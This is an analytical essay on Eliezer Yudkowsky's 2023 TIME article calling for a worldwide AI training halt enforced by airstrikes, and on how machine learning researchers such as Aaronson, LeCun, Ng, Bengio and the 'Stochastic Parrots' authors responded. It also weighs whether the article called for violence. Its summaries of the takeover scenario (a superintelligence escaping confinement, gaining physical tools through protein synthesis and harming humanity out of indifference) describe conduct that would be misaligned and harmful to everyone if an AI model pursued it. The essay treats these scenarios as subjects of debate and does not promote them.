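# How machine learning researchers reacted to the 2023 TIME article that proposed airstrikes on rogue data centers

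## What the TIME article proposed and when it appeared

On 29 March 2023, TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an opinion article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for about twenty years. He wanted governments to stop the training of large AI systems everywhere and indefinitely. He proposed that they enforce the ban even against countries that had never agreed to it and, as a last resort, bomb data centers that violated it. Earlier the same day, an open letter from a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had begun to circulate, calling for a pause of only six months.

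The two texts are easy to confuse, but they propose very different measures. A machine learning researcher (someone who publishes on or builds machine learning systems, in a university or a company) who attacked the idea of stopping AI that week may have been responding to either one.

### Yudkowsky and his standing

In 2000 Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI, it began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, the opposite of what Yudkowsky called for in 2023. His aims soon shifted, and according to the author's note published with his TIME article (2023), he has worked on making such a system safe since 2001. Over the following years he came to doubt that anyone would succeed.

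He left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems, never went back, and taught himself computer science, according to a 2025 New York Times profile that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*. In 2022, according to the profile, he announced a new strategy for MIRI called "death with dignity", saying that humanity was not going to solve the problem. Some readers took the announcement for an April Fools' joke.

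In 2010, according to the same profile, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, the London company that Google later bought, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became its first major backer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", a remark that the trade publication Data Center Dynamics repeated in its report on the TIME article. Altman added that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the technology he feared. In *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*, a Business Insider story on the article, Bhaimiya reported another journalist's guess that this was a jab.

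Yudkowsky's standing among machine learning researchers is a separate matter from his influence on founders and investors. Those researchers judge one another largely by peer-reviewed papers at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the papers mostly report experiments on working systems or prove theorems about them. Yudkowsky made his name writing mainly for the web, especially on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded in 2009. MIRI's short official biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, highlights his academic chapters in two anthologies, *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* and *Global Catastrophic Risks*. His best-known technical paper, "Corrigibility" (2015), written with colleagues, appeared at a conference workshop rather than in a main program. However, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss his ideas in their textbook, a leading one in the field.

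In 2023, a researcher could have had a full career in machine learning without reading Yudkowsky, while a younger colleague might have entered the field because of him. The Times reporter routinely met employees of the top AI companies who admitted, somewhat sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction had inspired their choice of career. The reporter also notes that others dismiss him as an extremist or a crank. Anecdotes like these are not enough to measure his reputation.

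Even people who share Yudkowsky's concern that AI could cause human extinction disagree about how far to trust him. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that he developed many of the first arguments and had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone else. But it also describes dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions from each stage of his career, and concludes that his estimates of the risk deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers on the problem.

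The author's note in TIME called Eliezer Yudkowsky a decision theorist "widely regarded as a founder of the field", referring to AI alignment, not machine learning. Business Insider's headline called him "an AI researcher". Earlier that month, Bloomberg had called him an "AI Doomer", a label critics use for people who think an AI catastrophe is likely.

### Training runs, GPU clusters and alignment

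The AI models at issue are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of numbers that no engineer sets by hand. A training run uses many chips over weeks or months to adjust those numbers until the model is good at its task, such as predicting the next piece of a text. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A GPU cluster is thousands of these chips that a company has wired together at one site.

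According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), most researchers accept the total computation used in training as a good proxy for how powerful a model is. This is why proposals to limit AI so often become proposals to limit computers, whose chips an inspector can count even without a way to measure intelligence.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. The problem exists because the makers specify only the training procedure. Any aims the finished model has result from that procedure and are encoded in what Yudkowsky calls "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". Researchers can so far interpret very little of these arrays.

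### The argument

The article is not a policy paper. Yudkowsky put into it an email from his partner about a child's first lost tooth and the fear that the girl would not live to grow up. Without such passages the argument runs as follows:

1. If anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI by anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.
2. Nobody can repeat the first critical attempt, because a failure kills those who would have learned from it.
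3. Nobody has a plan for succeeding at the first attempt, and finding one could take decades.
4. Therefore a halt of six months is too short.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Yudkowsky supports it by arguing that an AI that nobody has taught to care about living things will use people as material for other purposes, out of indifference rather than malice. He allows that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, but says this would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, none of which he thinks it has. He expects humanity to lose totally in a conflict with such an AI, and compares it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He also argues that an AI on the internet would not stay confined to computers, because laboratories already make proteins to order from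 emailed DNA sequences, which would let it get physical tools. In his view, the danger does not depend on whether the AI is conscious.

This is a thin defense of so large a claim. The comparisons illustrate what it would be like to face a much stronger opponent, but they do not show that present training methods would produce one. On that point, Yudkowsky only asserts that caring "could in principle be imbued into an AI" but that nobody knows how, and reports that "many researchers steeped in these issues" expect the same outcome. He gives no names or numbers. He had made the longer case over two decades of other writing, which few readers of a news magazine would have known.

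The disagreement over the second premise is different, because someone can accept that a hostile superintelligence would win and still expect AI to improve in visible steps, with failures along the way that do harm without killing everyone and that teach engineers what to fix. Yudkowsky answers that the important thresholds may not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing. He adds that if the field had to meet even the standards of a bridge for a couple of thousand cars, it would have to close the next day. That is a fair complaint about the engineering, but it does not settle whether the warnings would come in time.

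To support the third premise, he points to the two leading companies at the time. OpenAI said it intended to have a future AI do the work of alignment, and he thinks hearing this plan should be enough to make a sensible person panic. DeepMind, he asserts, had no plan at all. He estimates the time needed by rough analogy. The field took more than sixty years to get from its first ideas to the systems of 2023, and making a superhuman system safe could well take half as long, or about thirty years, which is sixty times the length of the proposed pause.

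Yudkowsky also explains why the researchers do not stop. He writes that many of them think they are heading for a catastrophe, and that more of them dare to say so in private than in public. But they keep working, he says, because each believes the others would carry on anyway. Economists call this a collective action problem, and Yudkowsky asks the rest of humanity to solve it from outside. He offers no figures for his claim about the researchers' opinions.

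### The demands

From "if anyone builds it" it follows that a halt with gaps is nearly worthless, since a single breach anywhere would be enough. That accounts for the severity of the list. The article asks for:

- an indefinite and worldwide moratorium on new large training runs;
- no exceptions, including for governments or militaries;
- the shutdown of all large GPU clusters and all large training runs;
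- a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, which is to move downward over the years;
- immediate multinational agreements, so that the prohibited work does not move to another country;
- the tracking of all GPUs sold;
- readiness to use force against a country outside the agreement that builds a GPU cluster: "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike";
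- a public diplomatic position that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers will accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

The ceiling has to fall because training methods improve. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result every year, then after three years a developer under a fixed ceiling could train a model that would once have required eight times the permitted amount. To keep capabilities from rising, the ceiling would have to drop to an eighth of its original level.

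Yudkowsky considered one exemption, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the level of talking or planning, but he said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. The article does not give a figure for the ceiling, define a "large" training run, or specify who would decide that a data center had gone rogue. Its only reference to the evidence for that decision is the word "intelligence", in the sense of spying. Yudkowsky also said that the United States must show China that it was not seeking an advantage, and that nobody should frame the matter as a conflict between national interests.

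The last two items on the list follow only for a reader who is nearly certain of the first premise. Let *p* be the chance that a rogue training run kills everyone, *q* the chance that a strike on it starts a nuclear war, and *f* the share of humanity that such a war would kill. Counting only people now alive, and assuming the strike stops the run, striking kills fewer people on average when *p* is greater than *q* times *f*. Yudkowsky writes as though *p* were close to 1, in which case the condition holds for almost any war that leaves survivors. If *p* is 1 percent, *q* is 10 percent and *f* is one third, the condition fails, because *q* times *f* is above 3 percent. These numbers are invented, and the article contains no such calculation, but they show that someone could take even a 1 percent risk of extinction seriously and still find the proposal indefensible.

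Whether the passage amounts to a call for violence became a dispute of its own, and Yudkowsky added clarifications on 30 and 31 March.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. The letter asks that the pause be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies cannot arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

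The letter's grounds are broader than Yudkowsky's. It cites propaganda and job automation as well as the fear that nonhuman minds might outnumber and replace people. Its longer-term proposals are ordinary regulation: new authorities, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. It shares one proposal with the article, which is to track large pools of computing power. But it expressly does not call for a halt to AI development in general, and nothing in it concerns military force.

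Staff of the institute wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in machine learning, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) from Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. Business Insider counted 1,125 signers in its story on the TIME article. Within days the institute claimed that more than 1,500 professors had signed, and its page has since shown 31,810 signatures in total. The early counts may be unreliable because the institute admitted that people had maliciously added false names before it was ready to publish the letter widely. The signers also include professors and others, such as Elon Musk, who are not necessarily machine learning researchers.

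Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He said that its six-month moratorium was better than none and that he respected the signatories, but he thought the letter understated the danger and proposed too little. He also thought it focused on the wrong threshold, "human-competitive" intelligence, when his concern was the later stage at which AI becomes smarter than people.

Yudkowsky and the institute disagreed less about the length of the pause than his title suggests. The institute conceded in its FAQs that the necessary work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that a pause would channel the political will to begin it. Yudkowsky saw no value in such a start. He wrote that he would back a plan for survival that needed only a six-month moratorium, but he saw no such plan.

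### March to May 2023

The letter's page is dated 22 March, a week before the public saw it. The institute had circulated it under embargo, and someone shared it on social media too soon, which may explain the gap. A post about it was on LessWrong by 04:04 UTC on 29 March. TIME's article is time-stamped 6:01 that evening in New York, about eighteen hours later.

- **14 March:** OpenAI released GPT-4.
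- **22 March:** Date on the Future of Life Institute's page for the pause letter.
- **29 March:** The pause letter spread publicly, and TIME published Yudkowsky's article in the evening.
- **30–31 March:** Yudkowsky issued his clarifications, and the Future of Life Institute answered questions about its letter.
- **12 April:** The Future of Life Institute published policy recommendations to go with the letter.
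- **Mid-April:** Altman said that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5.
- **1 May:** News broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and wished to speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war; Hinton and Bengio were among those who signed.

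## What machine learning researchers said in the first months

In the spring of 2023, well-known machine learning researchers said much more about the pause letter, which their own colleagues had signed, than about the TIME article. From 30 May they also argued about the extinction statement. Those who responded to Yudkowsky directly mostly disputed whether AI could kill everyone and seldom discussed his airstrike proposal. Their reasons for disagreeing with him sometimes conflicted, as some thought GPT-4 was astonishing while others considered talk of its powers to be advertising.

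### The conclusion follows, but the premises are unproven

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote a detailed reply on his blog in the week before 5 April, days after the article appeared. He was spending the year at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety. He had made his name in quantum computing, so he counts as a machine learning researcher mainly because of that job. *If AI scaling is to be shut down* responded to both the letter and the article, and Aaronson stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

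He put four questions to people who had signed the pause letter:

1. Would their reasons have applied to almost any new technology, such as the printing press, radio or the airplane?
2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. How would anyone ever know that it was safe to resume?
4. Had they been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier?

He put the most emphasis on the last question. He argued that if GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, companies should hurry to build GPT-5, which should be smarter and therefore safer. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too smart, he argued, the signatories should say so.

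Aaronson thought that Yudkowsky's camp, unlike many of the signatories, could answer all four questions. As he described it, the camp would say that AI differs from the printing press because AI could stand to humans as humans stand to orangutans. It would say that a six-month pause is far too short but better than nothing, and that it will be safe to resume when people understand AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why they will do nothing bad. It would also say that GPT-4 is frightening because it is extremely impressive. Aaronson called this position "intellectually consistent" and said its conclusions follow neatly from its premises.

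Aaronson praised the form of the argument but rejected its premises. He quoted the passage about the child's lost tooth and said that he too had a young daughter and a son and wanted to see them grow up. But he said the story leading from a training run for GPT-5 to the death of all carbon-based life had "a few too many gaps" for him to fill in. He could imagine how it might happen, but he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from various human stupidities, and he did not see why the first story should be a thousand or a million times likelier.

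The complaint about gaps is good because it targets the premise that Yudkowsky defended least in TIME. The complaint about odds is weaker. A commenter called Pat argued below the post that Yudkowsky's plan does not need odds of a thousand to one, and that even a 50 percent chance of doom would be enough. This seems right, at least for a halt to training. If catastrophe and rescue were equally likely, a halt would delay the rescue, whereas the catastrophe would be permanent. However, Pat did not fill in any of the gaps, and someone who cannot see how each step of the story leads to the next has no obvious reason to give doom even a 50 percent chance.

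Aaronson found the call for extreme caution "far from absurd" and granted that advanced AI might eventually need safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. He might support a pause after a single major human tragedy caused by a generative model. Yudkowsky could hardly accept that trigger, since he thinks the first critical failure may leave nobody to react to it. So the two men disagree about whether smaller disasters will come first.

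Aaronson said almost nothing about the airstrikes beyond mentioning them in his summary of the article, along with Yudkowsky's ranking of AI above nuclear war.

### The danger is imaginary or remote

Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta, argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter in April 2023. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, posted the conversation on LessWrong with a hostile commentary, as *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* (Mowshowitz, 2023). The post and its reader comments preserve much of what LeCun wrote in that exchange and elsewhere in those weeks.

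LeCun called a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, "utterly impossible". He said that debating the safety of human-level AI before anyone had a halfway credible design for it was like discussing the sex of angels. At worst, he said, engineers would fail to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them. He argued that a system would want to dominate people only if it were "specifically designed to do so", and that designers would obviously not do that.

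Yudkowsky's central argument is that designers cannot choose an AI's aims in this way, so in his last point LeCun is denying that alignment is a hard problem. He gives no reason for this in these remarks. One commenter suspected that LeCun would withdraw the claim if pressed.

He also compared AI systems to corporations, which are more capable than any single person and which society controls by law. Mowshowitz called this "Obvious Nonsense", and he and several readers cited the East India Company, which acquired armies and ruled a large share of the world's population before anyone brought it under control. Yudkowsky denied that corporations are superhuman in the relevant sense. He doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every dimension. He also cited the chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a huge team of players led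 by four grandmasters. A reader answered that chess permits only one move at a time, while in most economic work more people can do more things. That reply is fair for car factories but applies less to research, where a good idea may have to come from one person.

A reader who thought LeCun's estimate of the risk unreasonably low made a more useful comment. The reader separated two claims that LeCun tended to conflate: that there is no threat, and that people will see the threat and stop. Someone who makes only the second claim can support measuring risk and having institutions that can slow development. On this reading, LeCun and Yudkowsky differed mostly over how much warning there would be and how reliably a company such as Meta would hold back a product it could not make safe.

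LeCun also questioned Yudkowsky's training. He wrote that scientists learn how to avoid deluding themselves by doing a PhD, getting their research past an advisor and getting their papers through peer review. Yudkowsky, who left school after eighth grade, had never done a PhD or had to satisfy an advisor, and he had little experience of peer review. This is a weak argument about AI, because Hinton and Bengio had done all three and would soon be warning of extinction themselves. It is more informative as a sign of how an established researcher might hear Yudkowsky.

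LeCun accused Yudkowsky of hurting people by scaremongering, which he said frightened teenagers, and made a comparison to an asteroid. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun was a leading employee of Facebook, and that Facebook had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. People also attribute to LeCun a warning that this scaremongering could get people killed. Readers who discussed the exchange mention the teenagers and the asteroid but don't quote this warning, so its wording and date need to be checked against LeCun's own post.

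François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, later joined LeCun in a version of this complaint. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, both men were reacting to messages from an online forum of PauseAI, a campaign group, whose members described months of grief and trouble sleeping and eating. Chollet compared the people spreading the warnings to "eschatological cults". The members' distress explains some of the anger, since a researcher who is sure the danger does not exist sees only that the warnings frighten people. Neither the distress nor Chollet's comparison is evidence about whether the warnings are true.

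On 13 June, two and a half months after the TIME article, LeCun spoke about AI risk in general at an event in Paris where Meta showed its research to the press. He said the scenario in which people stumble into a superintelligence that escapes before they notice was "just preposterous". Kahn (2023) reports his reasons in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*. LeCun argued that people are not stupid enough to give "infinite power" to systems they have not tested thoroughly in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments where a failure does no harm. He also compared asking about AI safety in 2023 to asking about turbojet safety in 1930, before anyone had invented the turbojet. Turbojets sound frightening in the abstract, he argued, but careful engineering made them among the most reliable machines.

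The turbojet is an odd comparison. Engineers made jet engines safe partly by studying the ones that failed, which they could do because people survived those failures. Yudkowsky denies that people would survive a failure with a superintelligence, so the comparison can persuade only those who already expect to survive. The sandbox is a better answer because it would let engineers fail safely, provided the tests reveal what a system would do outside it.

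LeCun's remarks on existing systems seem to conflict with his confidence in testing. He told the reporters that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could not be reliably steered or controlled, and that guardrails around them might always be easy to overcome. Yudkowsky held a similar view, but LeCun drew the opposite conclusion because he expected developers to abandon such models almost completely within a few years in favor of better designs, including one of his own. More than three years later, developers have not abandoned them.

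Kahn also notes that LeCun's views suited his employer, Meta, which gave away many of its models. LeCun opposed plans, supported by OpenAI and Microsoft, to license the training of very large models. He said those companies wanted to suppress competition. Critics on LessWrong insinuated that LeCun was self-interested too, quoting Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

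LeCun's salary does not explain much, because he had said the same things years before there was any licensing plan to oppose. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, quoted a Facebook post from February 2016 in which LeCun called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and possible, if at all, only after some decades. LeCun wrote that it would take a series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a thousand-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He marked the post as not entirely serious. Still, it means that the TIME article cannot have turned him against concern about AI risk.

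Later in June 2023, LeCun told MIT Technology Review that the idea of a superintelligent AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". He also said in the article, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023), that it was "just insane" to worry about AI systems that would turn the universe into paper clips. The paper clips come from a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal without limit, which is similar to Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would use people as material out of indifference. LeCun evidently regarded Yudkowsky as representative of the whole view. When an interviewer for TIME's *Yann LeCun* later asked why he was so sure that AI would not threaten the world, he began his answer with "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world".

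Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and teaches at Stanford, had long been about as dismissive. In 2015 he compared the fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he focused on the downsides of a halt. On 7 April he and LeCun held a public online discussion of the letter, called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea". When the extinction statement appeared, he answered on Twitter that AI would help humanity deal with dangers such as pandemics and climate change, and so should go faster.

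A comment under Aaronson's post, posted under the name of Henry Kautz, a longtime AI researcher, makes a similar case. Kautz wrote that the letter's signatories were "playing with fire" because no government would keep a moratorium to six months or to language models. He expected research funding in the United States and Europe to collapse for years while China charged ahead. This is a serious objection to the letter, but it doesn't apply to the article in the same way, because Yudkowsky demanded a ban that bound every country and proposed using force so that no country could charge ahead. A critic of the article who worries about China has to explain why such a ban is impossible or not worth its dangers. Kautz had no reason to do so because he was writing about the letter.

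### The talk distracts from present harms

On 31 March, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Emily M. Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), issued a joint statement. Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after losing her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. Mitchell had also worked on AI ethics at Google and was by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. Bender and McMillan-Major are linguists. They were responding to the pause letter, which had cited their paper, and did not mention Yudkowsky, his article or airstrikes, though journalists and others sometimes count the statement as a reaction to him.

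In the text that DAIR (2023) published, they dated the letter to 28 March, which is correct for the American west coast, where it was still evening when the letter began to spread. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. The harms they wanted regulators to address were already happening:

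- companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to create products that profit a few;
- synthetic media reproduce existing systems of oppression and endanger the supply of information;
- power is collecting in the hands of a small number of people.

They asked for laws that would require companies to disclose their models' training data and architecture, and that would hold the builders responsible for their products' output. They also wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, including gig workers, migrants at automated borders, and workers traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems. They did not want to leave the decisions to academics enjoying an "AI summer", many of whom depend on Silicon Valley for money.

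The four authors were not quite fair when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because its drafters had asked whether machines should flood the world's information channels with propaganda. Mitchell made a more precise criticism in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, also from 31 March. She said that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and that the drafters had taken questionable ideas for granted and so set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added.

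The charge of distraction applies only in part to the TIME article. Fear of extinction may well draw public attention away from complaints about wages, but that has no bearing on whether the fear is justified. The statement's more fundamental objection is that phrases like "powerful digital minds" inflate what the software can do, lead people to trust it, and shift responsibility from the builders to the product. Anyone who accepts this will regard Yudkowsky's hostile superintelligence as an extreme case of the same mistake and so have a reason to reject his first premise, though the statement did not present the objection that way.

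Aaronson's fourth question shows how much the critics disagreed. He thought GPT-4 was jaw-dropping and could not understand people who belittled the technology while calling for a pause. "Stochastic Parrots" also belittled the technology, but Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote it, opposed the letter, so his objection does not apply to them.

Bender made the same argument about the extinction statement two months later. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 30 May that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed it, including Hinton, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In a Twitter reply quoted by the press-criticism magazine CJR, Bender said that "AI bros" scream "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy and bias, and she recommended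 pulling off the monster's mask, as in *Scooby-Doo*.

### Sympathy and partial agreement

Several machine learning researchers said in these months that AI might cause a catastrophe. Bengio, the most eminent to say so in the first days, published a statement on 5 April explaining why he had signed the pause letter. As readers quote it in the discussion under Mowshowitz's transcript, he wrote that not even the leading experts could be "absolutely certain" that such tools could never be used in ways catastrophic to society. Yudkowsky, by contrast, claimed certainty, and he feared what AI would do by itself rather than what people would do with it.

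Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, signed the pause letter and later the extinction statement. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge, also signed the extinction statement. By signing, they endorsed the texts, neither of which mentions the use of force.

A signature on the pause letter is weak evidence of concern about AI risk. The choice of six months had puzzled Aaronson until a friend in academic AI, who had long been skeptical of doom, explained why he had signed. Researchers had begun writing papers about the safety of ChatGPT, but the papers became obsolete when OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later, and the researchers did not want that to happen again with GPT-5. Aaronson remarked that six months might not save civilization but was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. The early list of signatories also included false names, among them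 LeCun's and that of the president of China, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

A Facebook discussion in late April, which a LessWrong reader copied under the same transcript, showed how little the leaders of the field knew about one another's opinions. LeCun told Aaronson that, as far as he could tell, neither Bengio nor Hinton gave any significant probability to AI killing everyone. Aaronson reminded him of Bengio's signature and statement, and said that Hinton had called the end of humanity through AI "not inconceivable" in a recent video. LeCun replied that "he", by which he probably meant Bengio, was worried about catastrophic disruption of political, economic and environmental systems. He doubted that the man feared a "Yuddite-style" takeoff, a pun on Yudkowsky and the Luddites. Within about five weeks, Bengio and Hinton had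 both signed the extinction statement. LeCun seems to have misjudged them, though he had known both for decades.

The pun also suggests one use of Yudkowsky's name in such conversations. LeCun could accept some of the concern about AI without conceding anything to Yudkowsky, by treating the worry as respectable when it came from a fellow laureate and absurd when it came from Yudkowsky.

Aaronson also wrote that people might be surprised by the diversity of opinion inside OpenAI, and by how many there had discussed slowing down "or even forcefully advocated" it. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that researchers were more worried in private than in public. But Aaronson gave no numbers, and colleagues who wanted to slow down did not necessarily expect everyone to die.

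Some advocates claimed much more than this evidence supports. In *Most Leading AI Experts Believe That Advanced AI Could Be Extremely Dangerous to Humanity*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum collected alarming quotations from prominent researchers and laboratories, contrasted them with LeCun's views, and concluded that such worry was now the dominant view among experts. The quotations refute the claim that no real expert takes the danger seriously. But they don't show what most experts think, since someone could compile an equally long list of quotations from LeCun, Ng and their allies.

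### Less prominent practitioners

People who work with this technology but are not interviewed by journalists argued about the article in public forums. Slashdot, a news site for programmers, opened a comment thread on it the day it appeared. The largest discussion with a known size was on Hacker News, a forum popular with software developers. According to frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News, one thread on the article drew 404 comments and 219 points, which are roughly equivalent to upvotes, and a smaller one drew 79 comments and 36 points. The ratio of almost two comments per vote suggests more disagreement than approval. But the users are mostly pseudonymous, so there is no way to tell how many had ever trained a model.

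Users of Reddit's machine learning forum had apparently begun arguing about Yudkowsky some weeks before the article. A user called SchmidhuberDidIt asked what researchers thought of a podcast in which Yudkowsky complained that they had dismissed him without engaging with his arguments. The user claimed no expertise but did not find the arguments particularly rigorous. The user also complained that "AI safety" now meant both AI ethics and preventing extinction, so an outsider could not tell which of the two a company like Anthropic was working on.

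The 199 responses to Aaronson's post are a different kind of small sample, drawn from people willing to read a long argument. One man, who said he had worked on the fringes of machine learning years earlier, shared many of Yudkowsky's worries. He compared building superintelligent AI to breeding a race of designer babies to outdo everyone else, and was glad that a shutdown was "apparently not a fringe idea any more". Adam Treat, a developer who had just published a tool for measuring how often language models make things up, called the six-month moratorium "an unserious proposal". He imagined a committee of Congress trying to understand the technology and turning the subject into a partisan spectacle. He preferred to shame OpenAI into publishing its methods for aligning GPT-4, since hobbyists were already running fairly powerful models on ordinary computers without such safeguards.

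Participants on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, discussed the letter on 29 March in a thread to which Carvalho contributed. One participant didn't assess the argument but wrote that when hundreds of experts and industry leaders start ringing the bell, it is time to pause and reflect. The names on the letter mattered more to many technical people than its reasoning, and Yudkowsky was the only author of his article.

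Vivek Haldar, a computer scientist, objected to the strikes on his website in *AI doomers will doom us*. He cited the biologists who feared in the 1970s that splicing DNA might create a killer virus. They drew up their own rules, he wrote, without involving the government and "certainly without advocating for airstriking labs". The precedent only partly supports him, because the biologists began with a voluntary moratorium on the riskiest experiments, much like the one the pause letter asked for, and the United States' main funder of medical research soon turned their principles into binding conditions for its grants.

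### Who is missing

Only one of the dated statements by established researchers deals with the TIME article at any length.

| Date in 2023 | Who | Where | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Bengio, Russell | Signatures | Pause letter |
| Week before 5 April | Aaronson | Blog | Pause letter and TIME article |
| 31 March | Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major, Mitchell | DAIR's website | Pause letter |
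| 5 April | Bengio | Blog | Pause letter |
| 7 April | Ng, LeCun | Online discussion | Pause letter |
| April | LeCun | Twitter, with Yudkowsky | AI risk in general |
| Late April | LeCun, Aaronson | Facebook | AI risk in general |
| About 30 May | Bender | Twitter | Extinction statement |
| 13 June | LeCun | Meta press event, Paris | AI risk in general |
| June | LeCun | MIT Technology Review | AI risk in general |

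LeCun takes up half of the rows because he enjoys arguing in public and reporters could count on him for a quotation. Many thousands of people published machine learning papers that year, and nearly all of them are absent. Some were probably wary of upsetting their employers. LessWrong readers speculated that LeCun wrote with Meta's personnel department in mind, but others replied that he could have kept quiet if that were his concern. A researcher's silence could mean that they thought the article too foolish to answer, quietly agreed with it or never read it.

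## Whether the article called for violence

Yudkowsky called for governments to use military force, but not for anyone else to use it. Whether that makes his article a call for violence depends partly on what "violence" means. People have argued about the word ever since, most recently after two attacks in three days on Sam Altman's home (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*). Readers also disagreed about what Yudkowsky had proposed, but his wording settles most of that disagreement.

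### Four readings

People have taken the proposal to mean at least four different things:

1. Private people should attack data centers.
2. Governments that sign a treaty should enforce it on one another.
3. Those governments should also bomb data centers in countries that never signed.
4. They should be willing to use nuclear weapons first.

Nothing in the article supports reading it as a call for private attacks. Yudkowsky addressed his demands to governments, which alone could carry out airstrikes, and he wanted them to fear a "shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the moratorium. He called his proposals a policy change and thought they could be adopted only if policymakers understood that their own children would otherwise die. Futurism, a technology news site, summarized his solution as shutting AI down "by any means necessary". He had not used that phrase, which could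 also include private violence such as a truck bombing.

Private attacks would also make no sense on Yudkowsky's premises. He thinks a superhuman AI would kill everyone no matter who built it, so wrecking one company's data center would not help while the others kept running. Three years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he wrote that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not reduce the deaths by 5 percent, because everyone would still die slightly later. Someone desperate to buy even a little time might not find this decisive. Yudkowsky also argues that violence loses a movement the sympathy of the public and of politicians, and that there will be no treaty without it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, writes that nearly all the prominent people who fear extinction by AI have consistently condemned any violence beyond the state's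 enforcement of law.

A moratorium without exceptions implies enforcement among the treaty's members, though Yudkowsky did not describe how that would work. The sentence about airstrikes proposes something more drastic. It begins, "If intelligence says that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", so the only use of force he spelled out is against a country that had not agreed to the moratorium.

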